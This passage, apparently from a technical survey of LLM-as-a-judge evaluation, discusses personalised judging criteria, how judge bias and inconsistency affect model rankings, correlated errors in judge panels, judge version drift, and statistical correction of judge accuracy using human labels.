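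These results may understate what current models can do, because the four judges were older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The study also didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgments later. If they would change many of their own labels, no judge could get close to 100%.

### Scoring several criteria and combining them

A developer can also collect a score for each criterion and let the weights vary by user, so that the same scores can favor different answers. Suppose three judges score the egg answers out of ten for accuracy, detail and brevity. Answer A gets 9, 3 and 9, while answer B gets 9, 8 and 4. A beginner might give these criteria weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which makes the totals 6.6 for A and 8.1 for B. An experienced cook might choose 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which makes them 8.4 for A and 6.9 for B.

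Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, learned from data how to combine the scores of ten judges. Each judge used its own rubric to score 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A language model played the users, as 14 personas such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each answer, the researchers picked one persona at random and tried to predict that persona's rating from the ten scores.

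The best single judge reached an R² of 0.353, meaning that its predictions explained 35.3% of the variation in ratings. A plain average of all ten judges reached 0.498, and a small neural network that learned how to combine their scores reached 0.578. Fitting a straight line to correct the scale of the scores was enough to reach 0.544, which is over half of the network's improvement on the plain average.

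This main version gives everyone the same score, because it doesn't know which persona supplied the rating. Its R² rose to about 0.69 when the target was the average rating of all 14 personas. Averaging works well for predicting a consensus, but it still judges responses for the beginner and the cook by the same standard. Separate versions trained for each persona do represent different users. Their R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. The gap may mean that the model played some personas more consistently than others.

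Another approach lets the user or developer name the qualities they want. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe each target as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, such as 0.25 for verbosity and 1 for correctness. The judge receives five similar examples with known scores and scores all the candidate responses on one quality at a time. A formula then picks the response whose scores s are closest to the target t:

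distance = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …)

On 500 prompts from HelpSteer2, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked the response closest to the target 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a baseline that put the target in the prompt and let the model choose directly. On questions about moral values, accuracy rose less, from 54.8% to 58.9%. Random choice would be right about half the time. Examples alone didn't explain the improvement, because adding them to the baseline prompt made little difference in tests with smaller models. The judge evidently did better when it only had to score each quality and the formula made the choice.

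The targets were random combinations of numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that people can describe what they want in this form. But once the judge has scored the responses, the developer can try a new target without running the judge again.

### Reporting a spread of verdicts

A judge that outputs "7" has usually assigned some probability to 6 and 8 as well. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. If a script records only the most likely score, the answers tie at 7. If it records the probability-weighted average instead, A scores 7.4 and B scores 6.2.

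Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a judge's most likely score with using the average of its possible scores, weighted by probability. On RewardBench and MT-Bench, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench without first writing out its reasoning, the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the gain came from pairs in which both answers had the same most likely score. These ties made up 17% of GPT-4o's pairs, and the average picked the right answer in 72% of them.

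This makes the judge better at applying one standard. To represent different users, the judge would need the spread of its verdicts to reflect how people disagree, as the reward models that predict a spread try to do. Wang and colleagues tested for this on 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes. GPT-4o's verdicts were more spread out where people disagreed more, but the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.27.

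Their results on 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses suggest that GPT-4o's spread reflects doubt about whether a response is right more than differences in taste. The spread's correlation with human disagreement was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but 0.02 for complexity and −0.01 for verbosity. Yet length was the most common cause of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024.

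Using the full spread brought GPT-4o's predictions closer to the human ratings on HelpSteer2. The distance between them, where 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.218 to 0.188 for helpfulness, but only from 0.186 to 0.179 for verbosity. The method had little success on MT-Bench. Reasoning also narrowed the spread. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Many current models reason before they answer, so their final verdicts may contain even less information about disagreement.

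### Seeing different qualities or weighing them differently

Two judges may choose different egg answers because they disagree about which one is more detailed. They may also agree that B is more detailed and A is briefer, but disagree about which quality matters more. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues call the first a difference in perception and the second a difference in prioritisation. They had 21 judge models compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 qualities.

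For each judge, they fitted a formula that predicts its overall choice from its separate verdicts:

P(judge chooses A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is 1 if the judge finds more of a quality in A and −1 if it finds more in B. Each w is the weight of that quality, and b is any general leaning towards A. In the egg example, A is briefer and B is more detailed. With b at zero and weights of 1 for brevity and 2 for detail, the sum is −1 and the judge chooses A with probability 0.27. Swapping the two weights raises that probability to 0.73.

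Judges mostly agreed when they compared responses on separate qualities. Among 19 of the judges, pairs that chose the same overall winner agreed on 91.9% of these comparisons, and pairs that chose different winners agreed on 85.9%. Both figures leave out verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, so they exclude many of the less certain ones. The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each quality in their overall choices. When Cao and colleagues fitted all the judges' overall choices to one shared set of verdicts on the qualities, the correlation between two judges' weights averaged only 0.575.

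This distinction determines whether steering can work. If a judge correctly identifies the briefer answer but values brevity too little for the cook, changing one weight fixes the verdict. But suppose answer A reads "About two minutes" and the judge wrongly believes it is the more accurate answer. Its d for accuracy then has the wrong sign, so giving accuracy more weight makes the judge more likely to choose the wrong answer. Correcting this error requires better knowledge, a reference answer or a different model.

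Cao and colleagues then kept the verdicts on the qualities fixed and learned new weights from the labels in each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with labels held back for testing rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain fell to 3.99 points without one dataset that had unusually clear differences in style.

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting the qualities beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning won on three of the four, perhaps because it can also change what a judge detects. Listing the six most important qualities in the prompt also helped, but less than reweighting on three of the four judges. Such a list doesn't specify how much each quality should count.

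The new weights matched a dataset's standard rather than one person's, and some of those standards came from other models or from benchmarks with correct answers. Learning one user's weights could also take a lot of effort from that user. In a test on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels, which would take about two to four hours at a minute each. With only 32 labels per dataset, two of the four judges did slightly worse than before.

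### Stereotypes, simulated users and personal data

A judge with too little information about a person may fall back on a stereotype of the person's group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the 2026 test of 23 open-weight models, found that prompting models to answer as a Black annotator had this effect and made their ratings less like those of real Black annotators. Adams and colleagues also warn that steerable models can inherit stereotypes from their training data. Using a person's own choices instead of demographic labels reduces this risk, as does letting the judge report low certainty. But a stereotype can also raise a judge's reported certainty, so a certainty threshold won't catch every case.

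Sprejer and colleagues used one language model to play all the raters, so their results measure how well some models predict the ratings another model gives when playing a child or a chief executive. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend adding a small set of human ratings. Simulation is still useful for finding faults in a method before paying people to test it.

A modest amount of human data can correct some of these faults. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small classifier on human annotations to flag unsupported facts about users, then had a model revise the flagged facts. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The last step was harder to fix, as reward models they trained on human ratings of personalised responses still matched those ratings only modestly.

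A personalised judge also needs personal data, and past conversations can reveal health problems, beliefs and family matters. Less detailed data may be enough. *Puda* (2026), a system that lets users control what they share, tested travel planning with different amounts of information. Using one set of abstract categories gave 97.2% of the score achieved with a long browsing history. However, the scores came from a judge model whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.5 with those of eight people. The *PERSONAJUDGE* results also suggest that some intrusive data isn't worth collecting, since records of clicks and reading times made predictions worse. For simple preferences, a setting such as "keep answers short" needs no history.

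### Keeping taste apart from correctness

If a judge adds up weighted scores, a strong preference can outweigh an error. Suppose a cook gives brevity a weight of 0.7, accuracy 0.2 and detail 0.1. The wrong answer "Two minutes" might score 10 for brevity, 2 for accuracy and 3 for detail, for a total of 7.7, while a correct but longer answer totals only 5.4. A judge that learned from this cook's past choices could make the same mistake, because nearly all of those choices would favour the shorter answer.

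The benchmark from Adams and colleagues deliberately allows this kind of error. Some of its targets specify low correctness, so the judge is scored as right when it chooses the less accurate response. This is a fair test of whether a model can follow any target, but a product should not offer every target to its users.

A safer procedure first applies the same check for errors and dangerous advice to every answer, using a reference answer or an expert's rubric where possible. It then uses personal preferences to rank only the answers that pass. Another reason for this order is that reweighting can't be relied on where judges disagree about the facts. *JudgeProfile* found that when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time.

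Ma and colleagues tried to separate taste from quality in their test data. Human annotators rated both responses highly for factual accuracy, with averages of at least 4.94 out of 5 for the preferred responses and at least 4.55 for the rejected ones. The preferred responses averaged about 4.9 for meeting the user's personal requirements, while the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. The separation isn't perfect, since the rejected responses also scored about half a point lower for helpfulness, and a judge could use that difference to pick the preferred response without knowing anything about the user.

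Personal information can matter when checking facts. Water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains, so a cooking time of ten minutes may be too short for someone who lives there. The judge should use the user's location to check the cooking time, then use the user's preferred answer length to compare the answers that pass.

### Comparing scores across users

The beginner's judge may give an answer 8 and the cook's judge 6 because the cook's judge is stricter, not because the answer suits the beginner better. Sprejer and colleagues simulated judges whose scores drifted up, down or towards the middle. The R² of a plain average fell by as much as 40%, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable because they had adjusted to each judge's scale. The learned combinations were less stable when the raters' scores were distorted. Their R² fell below 0.40 when half the simulated raters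 squeezed their scores from a range of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by comparing two models' answers separately for each user, then counting how many users each model wins. A strict judge and a lenient one then count equally, as long as each applies its own standard to both answers. The count still depends on the mix of users. A model that always writes long answers would beat one that always writes short answers where 60% of users are beginners, and lose to it where 60% are experienced cooks. Two companies with different users could therefore use the same judges and correctly choose different models.

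## From single verdicts to a ranking of models

A leaderboard combines hundreds of verdicts on each model, so a judge can make many mistakes and still put the models in the right order. The argument for replacing human raters depends on the judge's remaining errors not changing which model comes out ahead.

### What averaging removes

Errors that are as likely to help one model as another partly cancel out over many comparisons. A win rate from n independent comparisons has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 prompts and half a point for 10,000. Systematic errors don't shrink this way. If a judge's preference for bold headings adds 3 points to one model's win rate, it adds them whether the test has 100 prompts or 10,000, and the larger test only makes the wrong figure look more precise. The bias doesn't change the models' order if it helps them all about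 equally or is smaller than the gaps between them.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured random variation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten models on 500 Arena-Hard prompts ten times, with the same model version and a temperature of zero. Two runs gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons, yet the top three and top five contained the same models in every run. Kendall's tau between two runs averaged 0.96, which means that, without ties, about one of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Other judges were less consistent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three changed between runs at least half the time.

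The choice of prompts added more uncertainty than the reruns did. Ayyagari resampled the prompts and found that six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Gemini's leaderboard were too close to separate with 95% confidence. There would still be six if the judge gave the same verdicts on every rerun. A longer test would help separate these pairs but wouldn't resolve differences between judges. Gemini's ranking and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had a tau of only 0.42, which means they put about 13 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. Some of that difference may come from a length limit that cut off the longer answers, since judges may treat unfinished answers differently.

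### One baseline or every pair

Evaluators usually collect verdicts in one of two ways. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank the models by win rate. A round robin compares every model with every other, and a Bradley–Terry fit then estimates each model's strength from the results. If every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the models by their total wins.

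The round robin costs far more. With 22 models and 750 prompts, a baseline takes about 16,000 comparisons and a round robin takes 173,250.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They ran the full round robin of 22 models on the second version of Arena-Hard with five judges, then computed the ranking that would result from using each model as the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best baseline. Its ranking differed from the round robin on 5 of 231 pairs. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline, and its ranking differed on 21 pairs.

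If a baseline is very strong or very weak, many verdicts don't help rank the models, because nearly all of them lose to it or nearly all of them beat it. For example, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of the verdicts separated a typical pair of models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, a standard statistical test needs 617 such prompts to detect the lead. That requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline and 1,012 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

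Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models, and otherwise comparing each model with a mid-ranked baseline. Neither method corrects the judge's own errors. When DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair, its ranking had a tau of 0.495 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, only slightly higher than the average of 0.480 for single baselines. The Arena's voters saw different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement between the judge's ranking and theirs.

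### Preferences that form a cycle

Comparing each model with a baseline can replace comparing the models with each other only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The preferences are non-transitive when C beats A instead.

For example, a judge might prefer model X to model Y on 60% of prompts, Y to model Z on 60%, and Z to X on 60%. The table shows each model's win rate against each possible baseline, with a model's win rate against itself set at 50%.

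| Baseline | X | Y | Z | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 60% | Z, X, Y |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 40% | X, Y, Z |
| Z | 40% | 60% | 50% | Y, Z, X |

Each of the three models ranks first with one choice of baseline, so the choice of baseline determines the winner. In a round robin, each model wins 60% of its comparisons with one opponent and 40% with the other, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same strength.

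A judge can produce such a cycle without any random error. Suppose it chooses whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the answers rank X, Y, Z for accuracy, Z, X, Y for detail, and Y, Z, X for brevity. X then beats Y on accuracy and detail, Y beats Z on accuracy and brevity, and Z beats X on detail and brevity.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences among three models are non-transitive on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% however similar the models were.

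Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences depended on which answer came first. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a single random order. But some cases remained on instructions where the order made no difference, so the judge must also have weighed the answers differently from one comparison to the next. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences. Allowing ties also produced more of them.

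When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions and both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. The baseline still affected the ranking, because the win rates weren't fully consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. Only a fifth of the models kept the same rank across all 20 possible baselines.

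A round robin brought the ranking somewhat closer to Chatbot Arena's. The figures below are converted from Kendall's tau and are out of 190 pairs of models.

| Design | Pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena | The same, after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin put four or five more pairs of models in the order humans ranked them, while correcting for answer length did so for 17 or 18 more. On this benchmark, the judge's length bias distorted the ranking much more than the choice of comparison design did.

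Xu and colleagues also propose Swim, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It repeatedly estimates a new model's strength and matches it with opponents of similar strength, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do. A new model joining a leaderboard of 20 then needs to face only about five opponents, and the rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from a full round robin.

### Counting contradictions without human labels

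If a judge contradicts itself, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used this to test 13 judges without human labels. Each judge compared six answers to each of 650 questions, in all 15 pairs and in both orders. One measure of inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the two orders gave conflicting verdicts. The other is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

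When the six answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of pairs. When all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose to 25.0%. For GPT-5-Chat, the share rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. A judge that seems dependable when ranking very different models may do much worse at picking the best of several answers from one model, which is what developers need it to do when they train on its scores.

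The second measure adds little to the first. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes per question. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, and 25% of the 15 pairs had them, which accounts for 3.75 changes. Nearly all the inconsistency therefore came from pairs that got conflicting verdicts when the answers swapped places, and very little came from cycles.

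Across the 13 judges, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on questions with known correct labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between inconsistency and error rate. But the test can't detect a stable bias, such as always choosing the longer answer. Feng and colleagues also report that human raters gave conflicting verdicts on 33.2% of the harder pairs, a higher rate than Gemini's. The comparison is unfair to the humans because a different person judged each order, so their figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

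### Five judges rank nine systems

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, directly tested whether a ranking stays the same when the judge changes. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the results. Five judges from three providers compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, each with one visitor's vote. The battles covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs of nine systems. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and if its verdicts conflicted, the battle counted as a tie.

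Han and Kim predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did. They expected a median tau above 0.8, but the actual median was 0.667.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs ordered differently, of 36 | Extra preference for own provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | +19.3 points |
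| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | −13.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | +12.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | +17.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | −3.9 points |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 | – |

The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out votes for a tie but let the judges declare one, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The last column uses the voters as a baseline and shows how much more each judge favoured its own provider's systems than everyone else's. Luna's figure is too close to zero to indicate a preference.

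A biased judge can still have a high tau. Flash-Lite had the strongest preference for its own provider but tied for the best tau. Voters ranked Google's systems first and fourth, OpenAI's second and third, and Anthropic's last. Flash-Lite and Haiku both scored Google and OpenAI systems higher than the voters did and Anthropic systems lower, which mostly widened existing gaps. Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems, contrary to the voters' order, and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters placed it seventh. Flash-Lite's preferences could distort a ranking as much as Opus and Sonnet's did if Google's systems were weaker.

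The taus alone can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that declared ties and agreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but whose disagreements were random. All five observed taus, even Luna's 0.167, fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulations. With nine systems, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.056, and the voters' own preference was statistically clear for only 23 of the 33 pairs, so a few chance reversals among close competitors can change tau a lot. The provider comparison can detect a bias that tau can't, because each of its figures is based on 870 to 2,163 battles.

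Han and Kim also drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each of the 23 clear pairs and checked how reliably each judge picked the voters' winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Human votes often needed larger samples, so these judges' verdicts were less noisy than single votes. At every sample size, Sonnet failed to match the voters reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. For these pairs, averaging more verdicts mostly gives a more precise estimate of the judge's own preference.

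A developer without human votes might instead accept a result only if judges from two providers agree. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so requiring them to agree didn't catch it. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but it left only 8 conclusions, 7 of them correct, and none on the other 15 pairs. A second judge can help a developer spot a bad one, but agreement between the two doesn't show that both are good.

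Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. The two larger Claude models may also have disagreed with voters because they gave more weight to correctness, which single votes from visitors can't settle. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as a logistical reason.

### When judges agree on the ranking

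Other studies find almost no disagreement. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models answer 74 questions from examinations for Brazilian judges, including drafting full court judgments. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers. The four graders' rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means that all the graders gave the same ranking and 0 means no overall agreement. The two least similar rankings ordered only about 13 of the 253 pairs of models differently. In *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three judges also ranked models similarly on Chinese university exam questions, with rank correlations of at least 0.847.

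These tests made agreement easier. The models in Magis-Bench had average scores ranging from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, so most pairs were far apart, whereas Han and Kim compared nine popular systems that often performed similarly. The judges in Magis-Bench also had the examiners' official rubrics, which list the points an answer should cover. Han and Kim asked only which response served the user better, so each judge had to use its own standard.

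This agreement could still come from a shared bias. If all four judges in Magis-Bench overrated long, formal answers, their rankings could match just as closely. Pires and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend having people check a sample. They also had GPT-5.2 write answers with the rubrics in view. The judges gave these an average of 9.96, so they did reward answers that met the rubric. The test doesn't show whether the judges would also reward an answer that sounded right but misapplied the law.

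Agreement among judges can be a weak predictor of human votes. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which 12 judges compared answers in 1,460 battles. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. When a voter makes a mistake or has unusual tastes, every competent judge will seem wrong at once. In Han and Kim's own data, three judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But the same three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which of two systems voters preferred overall. Much of their apparent shared error on single battles was therefore probably noise in the votes.

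### Why nine judges can be worth two

As with human raters, a majority vote among judges corrects mistakes only when the judges make different ones. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but 70% when they always make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 people served as the correct answer for each item. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

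k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors predicted about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges would almost certainly be right.

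Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset, at 71.8%, and better than the panel on two others. But finding the best judge requires human labels, which a developer may not have. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so using the panel instead of picking a judge at random would improve accuracy by about 4.5 points on average.

A panel of judges can also outperform its best member even when the judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for e-commerce data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a different family helped more than adding another prompt. Asking the same model again helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So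 Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated verdicts from small and large Qwen judges. For the smallest judge, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

These figures depend on whose labels count as correct. If the judges side with a large minority of human raters on an ambiguous item, the formula counts this as a shared error. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed, and the level of disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent votes, or 13.5% with finer groups. Some of the correlation may reflect reasonable disagreement with the majority, but most of it seems to come from the judges.

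### Replacing or updating the judge

Developers retire old models, so a long-running leaderboard eventually needs a new judge. Ayyagari found that switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 changed the order of about 5 of 45 pairs, with a tau of 0.78 between the two rankings. The average MT-Bench score also fell from 8.33 to 7.64 for the same answers. If a leaderboard kept its old scores and used the new judge only for new entries, those entries would have a disadvantage of about 0.7 points.

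A newer judge isn't reliably stricter or better. Yang and colleagues tested 18 steps from one judge to the next larger or newer one. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two steps brought a clear gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by a larger amount with Sonnet 4.6.

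Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways a new version of a judge can differ from the old one, each with its own remedy. If every score moves up or down together, the developer can convert old scores to the new scale. If some items change places in the ranking, no conversion can recover the new order, so the developer has to score everything again. If the new version gives nearly every item the same score, the developer shouldn't use it for that task.

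Three model updates had different effects on how research proposals were scored. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of proposals chosen for known flaws, but not clearly stricter on ordinary ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, yet it wrote specific comments on each one. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. The problem was in turning its assessment into a score, and rewording the prompt partly fixed it.

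If a developer had used these judges to select the best 30% of proposals, the Mistral update would have changed 59% of the selection. The Qwen and Gemma updates would have changed 37% and 39%, although neither judge had broken down. Some of the selection would probably have changed even without an update, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and many proposals had tied scores.

An update can also happen without the developer's knowledge. Companies often offer a model under a name that doesn't specify a version, and *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that the model behind such a name can change. If a product's weekly score then drops, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell these two causes apart and simulates a silent update by giving the same judge a harsher prompt.

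Having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers each week makes it easier to tell whether the judge has changed. If the scores move by more than they do between ordinary reruns, the judge or its settings must have changed, because the answers haven't. Zhang and Yang propose a similar check before any planned replacement. It takes about 200 calls on items of known quality and tests first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the items' order has changed, and then whether all the scores have shifted up or down. The items should come from the task the judge will do, because results can differ between tasks. The Mistral update that failed on research proposals could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code.

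## Correcting a judge's errors with human labels

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a developer needs people to label some of the answers it has marked, because rescoring old answers can only reveal that the judge has changed. The developer can then estimate the judge's error rates from those labels and use those rates to correct a score based on thousands of unlabelled answers. This works best where each answer is simply right or wrong, because on matters of taste the error rates depend on whose labels count as correct.

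### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge that marks answers right or wrong can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity, q0, is the probability that it rejects a wrong one.

Suppose a judge has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, and model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge accepts 720 of the 800 correct answers and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so A scores 78%. In general, if θ is the model's true accuracy and p is the share of answers the judge accepts,

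p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

For model A, the correction gives 0.48/0.6, or 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, one that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the weakest and strongest models from 45 points to 27. The correction restores the gap by dividing it by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 0.6 here, but this increases random error by the same factor. If q0 + q1 equals 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally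 often, and no formula can recover the model's accuracy from its verdicts.

### How many labels the correction needs

In practice, nobody knows q1 and q0 exactly. People label a calibration set, which contains m1 correct answers and m0 wrong ones, and the developer counts how many of each the judge marked properly. With n verdicts on the test answers, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of about

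√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 10,000 of A's answers, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

| Method | Estimate of A's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 78% ± 0.8 points |
| Judge's verdicts, corrected with 200 human labels | 80% ± 8.5 points |
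| 200 human labels on A's answers, no judge | 80% ± 5.5 points |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and does not contain the true value. In a simulation with the same q1 and q0, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's mistakes cancelled out. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

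More verdicts would barely narrow the corrected interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Narrowing model A's interval to 10 points would take about 560 labels, split evenly between correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough, but its uncorrected score of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero with this judge, so the interval can extend only upward. They also suggest running a small pilot to find out which error rate needs more labels. For model A, labelling about two correct answers for every wrong one would cut the margin of error from 8.5 points to 7.8.

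The table also raises the question of why anyone would use the judge, since the same number of human labels gives a narrower interval without it. Suppose people label m random answers, q1 and q0 both equal q, and the judge's verdicts are unlimited. The corrected estimate then has a variance of q(1 − q)/[m(2q − 1)²], while human labels alone give θ(1 − θ)/m. The judge helps only if

θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

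| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Model accuracies for which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |

Under this method, a judge that is right 85% of the time on both kinds of answer is therefore worse than no judge, even if its verdicts are free. The method helps least with very accurate models, because a few human labels already give a precise estimate when accuracy is close to 100%.

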